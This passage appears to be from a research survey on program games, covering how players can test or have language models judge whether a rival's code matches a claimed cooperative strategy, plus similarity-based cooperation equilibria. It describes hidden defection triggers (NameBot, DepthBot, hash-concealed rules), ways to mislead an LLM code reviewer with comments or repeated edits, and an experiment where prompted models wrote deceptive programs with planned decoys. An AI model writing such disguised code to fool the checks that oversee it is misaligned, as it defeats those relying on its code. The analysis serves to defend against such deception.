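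Unlike Mokav's 81.7%, these results are not a detection rate, because nobody knows how many of the 439 changes affected behaviour. In 69 cases, none of the three methods found a difference. Hu and colleagues say most of these changes were minor, such as reorganised code or added type labels.

Tracking which lines have run would help against an opponent with a rule for round 777, since it would show that the line inside the rule had never run. But running a line does not guarantee a visible difference. DiffTestGen's tests ran 92.7% of the changed lines on average, but showed a difference in only 79.7% of the changes.

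Even a real difference may be intentional. For 70 changes where only DiffTestGen had found a difference, Hu and colleagues had a language model compare the differences with the developers' descriptions of what they meant to change. The model flagged seven changes as mistakes, and the researchers agreed that five were. In a program game, the rival program's author would write the description, so a player could not rely on it in the same way.

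DiffTestGen would also need changes before it could test randomised programs. It runs each test twice and discards the test if either program gives a different result the second time. Suppose it compares how FairBot and epsilon-GroundedFairBot play against DefectBot, with epsilon at 0.05. The tool would report a difference only if epsilon-GroundedFairBot cooperated in both runs, which happens once in 400 tests. It would discard almost one test in ten as unreliable, even though those tests contain the evidence the player needs.

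### Testing properties

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, built an agent that writes and runs property-based tests. The agent is a language model, Claude Opus 4.1, that can run commands and edit files. It reads Python code, looks for properties the code is supposed to have, and tests them with Hypothesis. If a test fails, the agent decides whether the code or the test is wrong. It corrects bad tests and reports the other failures as bugs.

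The agent worked through 100 Python packages and wrote 984 bug reports. One was about NumPy, a widely used package for numerical work, where a function that should never return negative numbers sometimes did. NumPy's developers accepted a fix.

Two of the researchers checked 50 of the reports and judged 28 valid, a false-alarm rate of 44% (95% confidence interval 30% to 58%). The rate for all 984 reports is probably higher, because the researchers drew the sample after using a model to rate the reports and removing the lowest-rated 20%. Keeping only reports with the top score worked better, as 18 of those 21 were valid.

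Some false alarms came from the agent misunderstanding what the code was for. For example, it reported that LookupDict, a class in the requests package, did not behave like an ordinary Python dictionary, though its developers had never meant it to. A player can make the same mistake by testing whether an opponent's program is unexploitable when its author claimed only that it usually cooperates.

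Naziri and colleagues tried the same agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten larger programs, including the database PostgreSQL, the compilers GCC and Clang, and the remote login program OpenSSH. They compared the agent with Proptest-AI, a simpler method in which a model writes tests from the documentation and never runs them.

Naziri and colleagues checked 30 randomly chosen failed tests from each method. Nine of the agent's failures and four of Proptest-AI's revealed real faults. The false-alarm rates were therefore 70% and 87%, though with such small samples the difference could be due to chance. The agent's rate is not comparable with its lower rate in the earlier study, because Maaz and colleagues checked reports that the agent had decided to send, not raw test failures.

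In a separate search for bugs, a model first discarded the failures it considered false alarms, and the researchers read each remaining case before reporting it. They reported 180 bugs in total:

| Result | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed and new | 65, of which 23 are fixed |
| Confirmed, but already reported by someone else | 44 |
| Rejected | 3 |
| Still waiting for an answer | 68 |

The 44 duplicates are still evidence that the method works, because the reports they duplicate appeared after the model's training data ended. The developers have rejected few reports so far, so careful filtering seems to remove most false alarms. However, nobody checked the failures that the model discarded, and some could have been real bugs. The model would be especially likely to discard a fault that an author had disguised as a design choice.

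Most of the 180 bugs were wrong results. Only 24 were crashes or cases where the program never finished, so a tester who looked only for those would have missed the rest. This matters in program games because a treacherous rival returns D, which is a valid move, rather than crashing.

In one test, the agent checked cronie, a program that runs jobs at set times. The agent read the manual, wrote its own 92-line version of the scheduling rules in Python, and compared its output with cronie's. It found that a job meant for every second day of the week, starting on Sunday, could also run at midnight on Monday. A player who has only a description of a cooperative strategy could use a model in the same way to write a reference program, but would still have to check that the program matches the description.

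The agent had more trouble when a program's output revealed little about its internal workings. For example, cronie's manual explains which lines in a file are settings and which are jobs, but cronie does not show how it has read a particular line. To find out, the agent filled a file with 1,000 settings, the maximum allowed, and added the line in question, so that cronie would report an error if it read the line as another setting.

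Programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma give a tester even less information, since each returns only C or D. One program might cooperate because it has simulated its opponent, and another because it has recognised its opponent as a standard test program. Both return C, so the tester needs another input on which the two programs would make different moves.

The agent's final test can also miss a fault that the agent has already found. In one session, the agent found that a function in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, failed on certain inputs. It reported the problem but then stopped generating those inputs, so its final test passed. A player should therefore read the agent's reports as well as run the finished tests.

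Tests written by language models can be wrong, so *BACE* (Silva and Perera, 2026) treats each test result as uncertain evidence. The system uses these tests to improve code. It estimates how likely a program is to be correct and how likely each test is to be valid, then updates both estimates with Bayes' rule.

A player can apply the same idea to a rival. Suppose the player thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival is honest and a 90% chance that a given test is valid. An honest rival always passes a valid test. In every other case, the chance of passing is one half. A failure lowers the estimated chance that the rival is honest to about 9%, while a pass raises it only to about 66%. If a dishonest rival is clever enough to pass every valid test too, it is as likely to pass as an honest one, so a pass leaves the estimate at 50%.

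### Faults that somebody has hidden

The programmers in all these studies were trying to write correct code, and none had hidden a fault from the tester. The tools looked for ordinary mistakes and for differences between versions or implementations. A brief search also found no experiment that applied differential or property-based tests to programs in a game. The closest was *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), in which language models predicted and classified the strategies of such programs. The paper reports that deceptive strategies emerged among the programs the models wrote, so players would have a reason to run such tests.

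It is unclear whether hidden faults would be easier or harder to find than accidental ones. A rule that mentions round 777 for no apparent reason may stand out more than a subtle rounding error, but an author who expects a language model to read the code can try to mislead it. In the study by Naziri and colleagues, the agent drew 78% of its properties from documentation. It is also instructed to test only what the code is claimed to do and to avoid inputs the code is not meant to handle. A rival's author could therefore add a comment that certain opponents never occur, and the agent might leave out the opponents that trigger the defection.

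### Four properties for a rival program

The following example, invented for illustration, shows how property-based tests might work in a one-shot program game. The rival's author claims that it is a conditional cooperator that behaves like this program:

```
StepBot(opponent):
    run opponent(StepBot) for at most 10,000 steps
    if it returned C: return C
    return D
```

The player tests four properties:

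1. The rival cooperates with CooperateBot.
2. The rival defects against DefectBot.
3. The rival makes the same move if someone renames the variables in the opponent's code.
4. The rival always returns a move within 20,000 steps.

Properties 1 and 2 need only one opponent each. For the other two, the player needs a generator of opponent programs:

```
make_program(depth):
    choose one at random:
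        "return C"
        "return D"
        "loop forever"
        "if opponent(Q) = C: A, else: B"    (only if depth > 0)

    Q is CooperateBot or DefectBot, chosen at random
    A and B each come from make_program(depth - 1)
```

The generator can produce simple programs such as CooperateBot, as well as TitForTatBot, DBot and OBot from the library of Duclaux and colleagues. They kept their library small because they were studying equilibria, which do not change when programs that always do worse than some other program are added. Such programs are more useful to a tester, because a rival's reaction to them might be revealing.

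The generator can produce 1,566,453 different programs with a depth of up to 3, but these show at most 81 kinds of behaviour. This is because each program can check only how its opponent plays against CooperateBot and DefectBot. The two results can combine in four ways, and for each combination the program can cooperate, defect or loop forever. A rival that responds only to behaviour would therefore need at most 81 tests. Property 3 is useful because a dishonest rival may also respond to the program's text.

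The new variable names should be as long as the original ones. Otherwise, an honest program with a limit on proof length, such as DupocBot, might fail because the longer text puts the proof over the limit.

Here is a fault that the properties catch:

```
NameBot(opponent):
    if the word "opponent" is not in opponent's text:
        return D
    run opponent(NameBot) for at most 10,000 steps
    if it returned C: return C
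    return D
```

NameBot cooperates with friendly programs that use the same variable name as the published examples, and defects against all other programs. It passes properties 1, 2 and 4. But if the generator produces a program that cooperates with NameBot, NameBot cooperates with that program and defects against the same program with its variables renamed. The testing library can then shrink the failing program to CooperateBot with its only variable renamed, which makes the hidden rule easy to guess.

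The properties miss this one:

```
DepthBot(opponent):
    if opponent's code has four or more nested ifs:
        return D
    run opponent(DepthBot) for at most 10,000 steps
    if it returned C: return C
    return D
```

DepthBot behaves just like an honest conditional cooperator against simple programs, but it defects against complicated ones. A real player's program could easily have four nested ifs. If that program cooperated because DepthBot had passed all the tests, the player would get 0 and DepthBot's author would get 4.

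Raising the generator's depth to 4 does not help by itself. DepthBot defects against the deeper programs whether or not their variables are renamed, so it still passes property 3. The player also needs a property that requires the rival to cooperate if the opponent cooperates with it within 10,000 steps.

Even then, the tests may miss the fault. If the generator chooses each of its four options equally often, only about one program in 40 has four nested ifs, and a third of those cooperate with DepthBot. The default 100 tests would expose DepthBot about 57% of the time, and 500 tests more than 98% of the time. A language model that read DepthBot's code could write such an opponent straight away.

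The four properties also leave out some things a player may care about, such as whether a rival cooperates with a copy of itself. StepBot passes all four, but two copies of StepBot defect against each other because their simulations of each other use up all the steps. A player who wants this cooperation has to add it as a separate property.

Cooper and colleagues point out that epsilon-GroundedFairBot is easy to write and works even when the opponent is hard to analyse, such as a large neural network. But it sometimes cooperates with DefectBot, so Property 2 would need a different form. If epsilon is 0.05, the player could run the program against DefectBot 1,000 times and accept it if it cooperates between 30 and 70 times. A real epsilon-GroundedFairBot would fail this test less than 1% of the time.

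As with SecretBot, a programmer could hide DepthBot's trigger behind a hash, in this case a hash of the opponent's structure without its variable names. The player could still reject DepthBot just from reading its code, since a program that decides by simulating its opponent has no obvious need for a stored hash.

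## Experiments with language models that judge programs by reading them

A language model can also judge whether the rival and the reference are equivalent by reading them, without running any tests. This takes seconds and is possible even for programs that are far too slow to run, such as DupocBot. Researchers have measured how often these judgments are right, mostly on ordinary software whose programmers were not hiding anything. The newest model in the scores below is GPT-5.1, from November 2025, so today's best models may do better.

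### Accuracy on ordinary programs

Wei and colleagues (2025), in *EquiBench*, tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs. Half the pairs are equivalent, so guessing scores 50%. To get pairs with known answers, they mostly relied on tools that rewrite programs:

- **Dead code.** A compiler finds statements in a C program that can never have an effect. Deleting one of these gives an equivalent program, and deleting a statement that does have an effect gives an inequivalent one.
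- **GPU code.** A compiler writes the same calculation for a graphics processor in several ways, for instance by handling a matrix in small blocks. The inequivalent pairs come from two different calculations.
- **Assembly.** A program called a superoptimiser searches for faster sequences of machine instructions. If it proves that a new sequence gives the same output, the pair is equivalent. If the new sequence fails a test, the pair is inequivalent.
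- **Contest programs.** Two accepted solutions to the same problem count as equivalent, and an accepted and a rejected one as inequivalent. These labels are less certain, because a contest's tests can miss a bug.

The contest programs make up three of the six categories, depending on whether the programs use different algorithms, renamed variables or both.

| Category | Average of 17 models | Best model |
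|---|---|---|
| Dead code | 47.9% | 68.8% |
| GPU code | 52.4% | 62.3% |
| Assembly | 65.8% | 84.5% |
| Contest, different algorithms | 67.3% | 84.2% |
| Contest, renamed variables | 76.4% | 91.5% |
| Contest, both | 67.0% | 83.2% |

OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, had the best overall score, 78.0%. Wei and colleagues also tried other prompts on four models. Showing these models solved examples, or asking them for an explanation before they answered, changed their overall scores by less than three points.

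On GPU code and assembly, most of the errors went in one direction. The models took heavily restructured programs for different ones:

| Model | GPU, equivalent pairs | GPU, inequivalent pairs | Assembly, equivalent pairs | Assembly, inequivalent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 27.5% | 90.5% | 69.5% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.0% | 94.0% | 57.5% | 99.0% |
| o1-mini | 2.5% | 99.0% | 50.0% | 98.5% |
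| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.5% | 93.0% | 44.0% | 94.5% |

In a program game, this kind of error prevents cooperation. If an honest author restructured the reference as heavily as these GPU programs were restructured, a player who trusted o3-mini would reject that author's program 72.5% of the time, and both players would then get 1 instead of 3.

The high scores on inequivalent GPU pairs may not carry over to treacherous rivals, because those pairs compute different things, while a treacherous rival would closely resemble the reference program. Wei and colleagues tried two examples closer to that case. They started from an equivalent GPU pair that o3-mini had judged correctly and, in each example, deleted one of two instructions that make parallel threads wait for each other. If either instruction is missing, some threads can read data before it is ready or overwrite data that others still need. The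 model still judged the programs equivalent in both examples. After a hint that the waiting instructions were gone, it got both right and explained why.

### Small changes to a trusted program

*LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (Oza, Govil and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark called CETBench, which starts with pairs of Python solutions to contest problems and applies one to five small random edits. Each of the seven kinds of edit has a harmless and a harmful version. For example, one kind reverses an if condition. The harmless version also swaps the two branches, while the harmful version leaves them where they were. The researchers ran the contest's tests to confirm that harmless edits changed no result and that harmful ones changed at least one.

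The pairs that started as two identical copies are the most relevant here, since a rival's author could also take a trusted program and change a few lines. The table shows how often each model gave the right answer on them:

| Model | Harmless edits: answered "equivalent" | Harmful edits: answered "not equivalent" |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.0% | 0.2% |
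| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 98.0% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 97.0% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5-nano (August 2025) | 98.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 90.5% | 93.0% |

The small open models mostly answered "equivalent" whenever two programs looked alike. Across all pairs, the edits lowered Qwen's average accuracy from 80.6% to 69.2% and Mistral's from 76.3% to 56.6%. The three OpenAI models' averages rose slightly, partly because harmful edits leave fewer equivalent pairs, and these models are better at inequivalent ones. If equivalent and inequivalent pairs get equal weight, GPT-5.1's accuracy falls slightly, from 84.7% to 83.9%, while GPT-4o's still rises, from 84.9% to 85.7%. The paper's title therefore describes the small models better than the large ones.

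GPT-5.1 had a different weakness. Before any edits, it recognised as equivalent only about 54% of the pairs in which two people had solved the same problem correctly in different ways. This may be partly because CETBench doesn't show the model the contest problem. Two correct solutions can differ on inputs that the problem rules out, so a model that doesn't know which inputs are valid could reasonably call them inequivalent. A player who asks a model about a rival should therefore specify the set X of inputs.

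The models also sometimes answered correctly for the wrong reasons. Oza and colleagues read the models' written reasoning for pairs of different algorithms in which one program contained a harmful edit. The reasoning behind many of the correct "no" answers cited the harmless difference between the algorithms and missed the edit. GPT-4o detected 81.0% of the harmful edits to otherwise identical copies, but only 65.5% when asked to reason in writing before answering.

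Training on examples helped the small models a lot. Mistral 7B noticed 0.2% of the harmful edits to identical copies before this training and 77.0% after. But the training examples contained the same seven kinds of edit as the test, and a rival's author can use a different kind.

These scores can also be used to estimate roughly how much the verdicts help a player in a game. Suppose half of all rivals are harmlessly edited copies of the reference, and the other half contain an edit that makes them defect. The player cooperates if GPT-5.1 answers "equivalent" and defects otherwise, and the harmless copies do whatever the player does. With the payoffs used so far and GPT-5.1's rates from the table, the player averages 1.87 points, compared with 1.5 for cooperating with everyone and 2 for using a perfect judge.

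This calculation assumes that the dishonest authors choose their edits at random. An author who can use the same model could instead try edits until one passes. If each harmful edit independently has a 7% chance of passing, 42 attempts give a 95% chance of finding one that does. If every dishonest author does this, the player's average falls to 1.4 points, which is less than the player would get by ignoring the model and cooperating with everyone.

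### Asking for an input instead of a verdict

Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani (2025), in *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models*, train models on a task in which a bare verdict isn't enough. It is a game between two language models, a generator and an evaluator:

1. The generator receives a program P. It writes a similar program Q that is not equivalent to P, along with an input on which the two differ.
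2. A computer runs both programs on that input. If they behave the same, the generator loses.
3. The evaluator receives P and Q, but not the input. It wins if it finds any input on which they differ.

In one example, P computes Fibonacci numbers and returns 0 for every input of 0 or below. The generator makes Q by changing the condition "n <= 0" to "n == 0", and gives −1 as its input. P returns 0 for this input, while Q calls itself until it hits a limit. The evaluator could win with any negative number.

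The researchers first trained the generator to write harder variants of short Python exercises. They measured each variant's difficulty by how often an untrained evaluator failed on it in ten tries. After seven rounds with GPT-4o mini, they trained the evaluator once on its own correct answers. On variants of exercises that neither model had seen in training, the evaluator's success rate rose from 88.4% to 91.7%. The generator had not become very good at fooling the evaluator, so this test does not show how well the evaluator would do against a skilled deceiver.

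The training helped little on other tasks. On two benchmarks that ask whether code has a security flaw or whether a patch fixes one, the gains were below one percentage point when the models answered directly. Another benchmark starts each piece of code by swapping two of Python's built-in functions, such as `print` and `len`, so the version that looks normal is wrong. After training, GPT-4o mini's score rose from 1.65% to 5.35%, while GPT-4.1 nano's fell from 2.80% to 2.50%. Both final scores are far below the 50% that guessing would give, because the models usually chose the normal-looking version. DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, scored 94.0% on a tenth of the same benchmark.

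An earlier version of the paper reported a larger gain for GPT-4.1 nano, but the program that checked the inputs had a bug. It tested whether two outputs were the same object in memory, not whether they had the same value, and two identical lists can be separate objects. As a result, the training data included some inputs that were counted as distinguishing two programs even though both programs gave the same output.

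Miceli Barone and colleagues also prove that no evaluator can always win, even though it knows that the two programs differ. Let A be any program that takes no input:

```
First(x):
    if x == 0:
        run A
        return 1
    loop forever

Second(x):
    if x == 0: return 1
    return First(x - 1)
```

If A halts, the two programs differ only on input 1, where First runs forever and Second returns 1. If A never halts, they differ only on input 0. An evaluator that always found the input on which they differ could therefore tell whether A halts, which no algorithm can do. If both programs always return an answer, this obstacle disappears, but the search can still take far too long. In the paper's example, the generator hides the difference behind a cryptographic hash, like the secret discussed earlier.

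The programs in this game always behave differently, so the evaluator never sees an equivalent pair. *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification* (Poon and Miceli Barone, 2026) added equivalent pairs of Haskell programs, each with a computer-checked proof. According to Miceli Barone and colleagues, these proofs account for most of the improvement in reasoning. On EquiBench, the trained model improved a lot on contest programs with different algorithms or renamed variables, but little or not at all on dead code, GPU code and assembly.

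### Predicting cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

The closest evidence from games comes from SPARC, a benchmark by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner. It contains 239 repeated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies from the Axelrod library. A model reads a strategy's Python code and predicts whether it will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers compare the prediction with a simulated match.

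Names and comments can give a strategy away, so there are two harder versions. One removes the comments and replaces the class names, such as the one that identifies tit for tat. The other also replaces the names of all functions and variables with meaningless strings. These are some of the scores, from 2025:

| Model | Original code | Class names masked | All names obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
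| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning first | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning first | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning first | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answer only | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

Reasoning before answering helped every model the researchers tried it on, unlike in EquiBench and CETBench. Written reasoning may be better suited to following a strategy through ten rounds, which is a step-by-step calculation, than to judging how a program behaves on all inputs.

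Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner don't report how many of the 239 strategies cooperate in all ten rounds, which makes the scores hard to interpret. If 70% did, a model could score 70% by always answering yes.

The models did worse on the 85 strategies that use random numbers than on the other 154. Some of this gap may come from the labels rather than the models. A strategy that defects with 5% probability in each round has about a 60% chance of cooperating ten times in a row, so if one simulated match decides its label, even a perfect reader of the code would often be marked wrong.

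Because obfuscation has only a small effect on accuracy, a player can delete the comments and rename everything in a rival's code before showing it to a model, so that the code's author cannot mislead the model with friendly names or false explanations. For o4-mini, this lowered accuracy by less than four points compared with the original code. Miceli Barone and colleagues also removed comments in their game to block simple tricks like these. Text inside quotation marks may survive, though, which is why about 2% of SPARC's obfuscated programs still contained traces of the original strategy's name.

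Even a perfect score on SPARC would give little information about whether a strategy is safe to cooperate with. CooperateBot, tit for tat and grim trigger all count as cooperative, because none of them defects against an opponent that always cooperates. A strategy that plays tit for tat for ten rounds and then always defects also counts. SPARC's ten-round match covers only ten of the 1,023 histories that a deterministic program can face in that many rounds, and the opponent never defects in any of them.

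Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner argue that an agent could reciprocate if it could reliably tell whether an opponent's code is conditionally cooperative. But SPARC's label doesn't distinguish conditional from unconditional cooperators. A player could also determine this label without a language model, by running the strategy for ten rounds. The benchmark is better evidence that models can follow strategic code than that they can certify code as conditionally cooperative.

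### What models write when they play

In another experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had two copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs that play against each other. In each of ten stages, each copy wrote a program for a ten-round match. It could read the program its opponent wrote in the previous stage, and its own program could read the opponent's current one during the match. The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move on a grid and can take coins that belong to the opponent.

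The researchers gave the copies one of three goals: to maximise their score, to do so cooperatively, or to do so by deception where that helped. GPT-4o then compared each program with the opponent's previous one and classified only 9.9% as developed independently of the opponent. Most of the programs that copied the core of the opponent's code came from the cooperative players. Only the deceptive players regularly wrote programs meant mainly to mislead.

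The instructions suggested misleading the opponent through the code's logic or presentation, so this last result shows that the model can deceive when prompted, but not how often it does so unprompted. GPT-4o also read each player's private plan, so it may have classified some programs by the player's intentions.

One deceptive player in the Coin Game planned to disguise a program that looks one move ahead. It would reuse the opponent's helper functions to make the code look familiar, add a decoy function that appeared to make the decision, and include a comment describing the program as a slightly improved simple rule. The published program does look one move ahead and has harmless-sounding function names, but it contains neither the decoy nor the comment. The instructions for writing the code had forbidden comments. A reader who traced what the program does would easily find the look-ahead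 calculation.

In these matches, the deceptive players did not outscore their opponents by much, and they took only a moderate amount from the cooperative ones.

The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage, and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they also became simpler, and many ended up as variants of tit for tat. Between stages, the models still read the opponent's previous program and adapted to it. But a player who relied on that reading could miss a change in the current program, for example if a rival wrote tit for tat for nine stages and a different program in the tenth.

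In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) propose using language models as "approximate interpreters" of other players' strategies. Many game-playing systems are neural networks with millions of parameters, which another player cannot easily read. If players instead write their strategies as code, a language model can read an opponent's strategy and write a response to it. The method then runs the response against the opponent, gives the model the scores and any error messages, and asks it to improve the code. The players take turns updating their strategies this way.

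The researchers tested the method with o4-mini on games in which the players' interests coincide. In three small games where both players always receive the same payoff, the programs almost immediately found the best joint choice. In a grid game where two players must collect food together, results varied widely and got worse in later steps.

Neither player in these games had a reason to deceive the other. Lin and colleagues say that sharing source code this openly is justified in fully cooperative settings, or when one system plays both sides of a zero-sum game to find an equilibrium. The method would also need to change before it could produce cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The model reads the opponent's code while writing its program, but the finished program does not read that code. Its move therefore cannot depend on the opponent's code, so the best response is to defect.

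### Verdicts, inputs and proofs

A language model can give a player three kinds of evidence about a rival:

| Evidence | Inputs it covers | How someone else can check it |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict, such as "equivalent" | All of them, with an unknown chance of error | Ask again, or ask another model |
| A distinguishing input | One | Run both programs on it |
| A formal proof of equivalence | Every input in the stated set | Run a proof checker |

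Suppose a model compares SlowForgiver with tit for tat and answers that they are not equivalent. To rely on that answer alone, the player would have to know how reliable the model is on programs like these. If the model also gives the history D, D, C as a counterexample, the player can run both strategies on that history and see that their moves differ, whether or not the model is reliable. The rival's author can repeat the check and cannot reasonably dispute the result. Randomised programs need repeated runs. If one program seems to run forever, the player has to set a time limit and decide whether exceeding it counts as a difference.

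When a model answers "not equivalent", a player should therefore ask it for an input on which the two programs' outputs differ. On EquiBench's GPU code, the models in the table of errors gave that answer for more than 70% of the equivalent pairs. Asking for such an input would have exposed these errors, and the player could then still cooperate with an honest rival that the model had rejected.

No single input can show that two programs are equivalent, and failing to find a difference is weak evidence if the rival's author may have hidden one. The player can accept the answer "equivalent" without trusting the model only if there is a proof. In the work of Duclaux and colleagues, language models wrote most of the proofs and Lean checked every step. If neither the model nor the rival's author can supply a proof, the player has only an estimate, and the error rates measured so far come from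 programs that nobody had designed to fool the model.

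## Games in which programs act on how similar the opponent is

Many checks on an opponent's program give a degree of similarity rather than a yes or no. Two programs might agree on 297 of 300 test inputs, or differ in four lines of code. A player who accepts only a perfect match will reject many honest opponents. A player can instead cooperate when the opponent is similar enough, but this works only if a player who defects more also looks less similar.

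### Cooperating below a threshold

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, study games in which programs do not see each other's source code. Each program receives one number that measures how different the two programs are, and bases its move on that number. They call these *diff meta-games*. The simplest useful program has a threshold:

```
ThresholdBot(theta)(difference):
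    if difference <= theta: return C
    return D
```

Suppose both players must submit a ThresholdBot, so each chooses only its threshold, theta. The difference between the programs is the distance between their thresholds. Each program receives this distance plus its own random error between 0 and 1.

Suppose player 1's threshold is 0.5 and player 2's is 0.75, so the distance is 0.25. Player 1's program cooperates when 0.25 plus its error is at most 0.5, which happens 25% of the time. Player 2's program cooperates 50% of the time. With the payoffs used so far, player 1 averages 2.25 points and player 2 averages 1.25. Player 2 would do better with a threshold of 0.5, because both programs would then cooperate half the time and each player would average 2 points.

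One might expect the players to keep undercutting each other until both always defect. But once the thresholds are equal, going lower no longer pays. Suppose both thresholds are 1, so both programs always cooperate, and player 1 considers a lower one:

| Player 1's threshold | Player 1 defects | Player 2 defects | Player 1's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 10% | 2.9 |
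| 0.7 | 60% | 30% | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

If player 1 lowers its program's threshold by 0.1, the program defects 20% more often, because its threshold is stricter and the distance it receives is larger. Player 2's program is affected only by the larger distance, so it defects 10% more often. Player 1 gains one point each time it defects but loses three each time player 2 does. Raising the threshold above 1 doesn't help player 1 either, because it only makes player 2 defect more.

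The opponent's cooperation therefore has to be worth at least twice as much as the gain from defecting. If mutual cooperation paid 1.5 points instead of 3, and defecting against a cooperator paid 2.5, a player who lowered the threshold by 0.1 would gain 0.2 points and lose only 0.15, so cooperation would break down.

With the original payoffs, any two equal thresholds between 0 and 1 form an equilibrium. Any two thresholds of 0 or less also form one, in which both programs always defect. The signal makes cooperation possible, but the players still have to settle on a high threshold.

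The shape of the error distribution matters more than the size of the errors. If every error is ten times as large, the players can choose thresholds ten times as high and play the same game as before. But normally distributed errors have no upper limit, so no threshold guarantees cooperation and no equilibrium is fully cooperative. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when the opponent's cooperation is worth exactly twice the gain from defecting, neither threshold can exceed the most likely error. With normally distributed errors, each program therefore cooperates at most half the time. With the payoffs used here, the same kind of calculation gives a limit of about 96%.

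### Which outcomes a signal allows

A one-bit signal can support any outcome that full access to source code can, if the signal is chosen to suit that outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any outcome that gives each player at least what they could guarantee themselves is an equilibrium under some difference signal. The signal is 0 if the players submit one particular pair of programs and 1 otherwise. Each of those programs plays its part in the outcome if the signal is 0 and punishes the other player if it is 1. CliqueBot works the same way, except that it makes the comparison itself.

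Such a signal can also support unfair outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, one player could always cooperate and earn 1.5 points while the other cooperates half the time and earns 3.5. A second theorem rules this out for signals that measure similarity more naturally. It requires three things of the signal. No program can look more similar to a given program than a copy of it does, the signal must work the same way for both players, and a very different program must be able to behave in any way without the signal showing which way it behaves.

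The game must also be symmetric, and each player's move must add a fixed amount to each payoff whatever the other player does. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here meets both requirements, since cooperating gives the opponent 3 points and defecting gives oneself 1. Under these conditions, both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on. The rough reason is that a player who was getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other player's program.

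Equal treatment is necessary. Suppose player 2's program sometimes gets a signal that exact copies differ, while player 1's program always gets the correct signal. Player 2's program then occasionally defects against a copy that cooperates, so player 2 earns more despite having worse information.

### Learning to cooperate with similar programs

Oesterheld and colleagues built a Prisoner's Dilemma for small neural networks to find out whether programs can learn this behaviour. Each network receives ten numbers and the difference signal, and returns three numbers. The difference signal is the average distance between the networks' outputs on 50 test inputs, plus some noise, so it is a graded form of differential testing. One fixed function stands for cooperation and another for defection, and payoffs depend on how close the networks' outputs are to those of each function. Both players get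 −1 if they fully cooperate and −5 if they fully defect.

The networks took turns improving their play against each other. None of the 26 runs that started from random networks led to cooperation, and the average payoff was −5.26. A network gains by cooperating with similar opponents only if its opponent already does the same, which random networks don't do.

Next, the researchers began by training each network separately to do well against an exact copy of itself and against random networks. After this training, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, a little more than halfway from full defection to full cooperation. The two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average, as one would expect from the theorem about equal payoffs.

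The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage but lost some of that cooperation when they trained against each other. The first stage taught them only to tell copies from random networks, which Oesterheld and colleagues warn may not prepare a network for an uncooperative opponent that has itself been trained. They also tried LOLA, a method in which each network's training accounts for how its opponent will learn. Networks trained this way sometimes learned to cooperate without the first stage, but this happened in at least three of five runs for only 6 of 128 settings.

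Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested a similarity-based cooperator inspired by this work, in their games between programs written by language models.

### Acting on a belief about the opponent

Duclaux and colleagues give each program a belief about its opponent instead of a single number. The belief assigns a probability to each of the eight programs in their library, with higher probabilities for programs similar to the one the opponent submitted.

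One measure of similarity is behavioural distance, the number of opponents in the library, out of eight, against which two programs make different moves. The other, syntactic distance, compares the programs' syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code. It is the number of parts that must be inserted, deleted or relabelled to turn one tree into the other, divided by the size of the larger tree.

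A program at distance d from the real opponent gets a weight of e^(−d/T), and the weights are scaled to add up to 1. The temperature T controls how vague the belief is. At T = 0 the real opponent has probability 1, and at infinite T all eight programs are equally likely.

For example, suppose the opponent is TitForTatBot, which copies how its own opponent plays against CooperateBot. With the behavioural distance and T = 1, the belief is as follows:

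| Program | Distance from TitForTatBot | Probability | TitForTatBot cooperates with it | DupocBot cooperates with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TitForTatBot | 0 | 70.7% | yes | yes |
| DupocBot | 2 | 9.6% | yes | yes |
| EBot | 2 | 9.6% | no | no |
| CooperateBot | 3 | 3.5% | yes | yes |
| DBot | 3 | 3.5% | no | no |
| OBot | 4 | 1.3% | yes | no |
| CupodBot | 4 | 1.3% | yes | no |
| DefectBot | 5 | 0.5% | no | no |

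Each program in the library has a version that acts on beliefs. It adds up the probabilities of all the programs it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a level called the *caution parameter*. The version of DupocBot looks like this:

```
TauDupocBot(k, caution)(belief):
    total = 0
    for each program q with a positive probability:
        if there is a proof, of length at most k, that q cooperates
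           when it is certain that it faces TauDupocBot(k, caution):
            total = total + probability of q
    if total >= caution: return C
    return D
```

In the table, DupocBot would cooperate with TitForTatBot, CooperateBot and a copy of itself, which together have a probability of 83.8%. So TauDupocBot cooperates at a caution of 0.8 and defects at 0.9.

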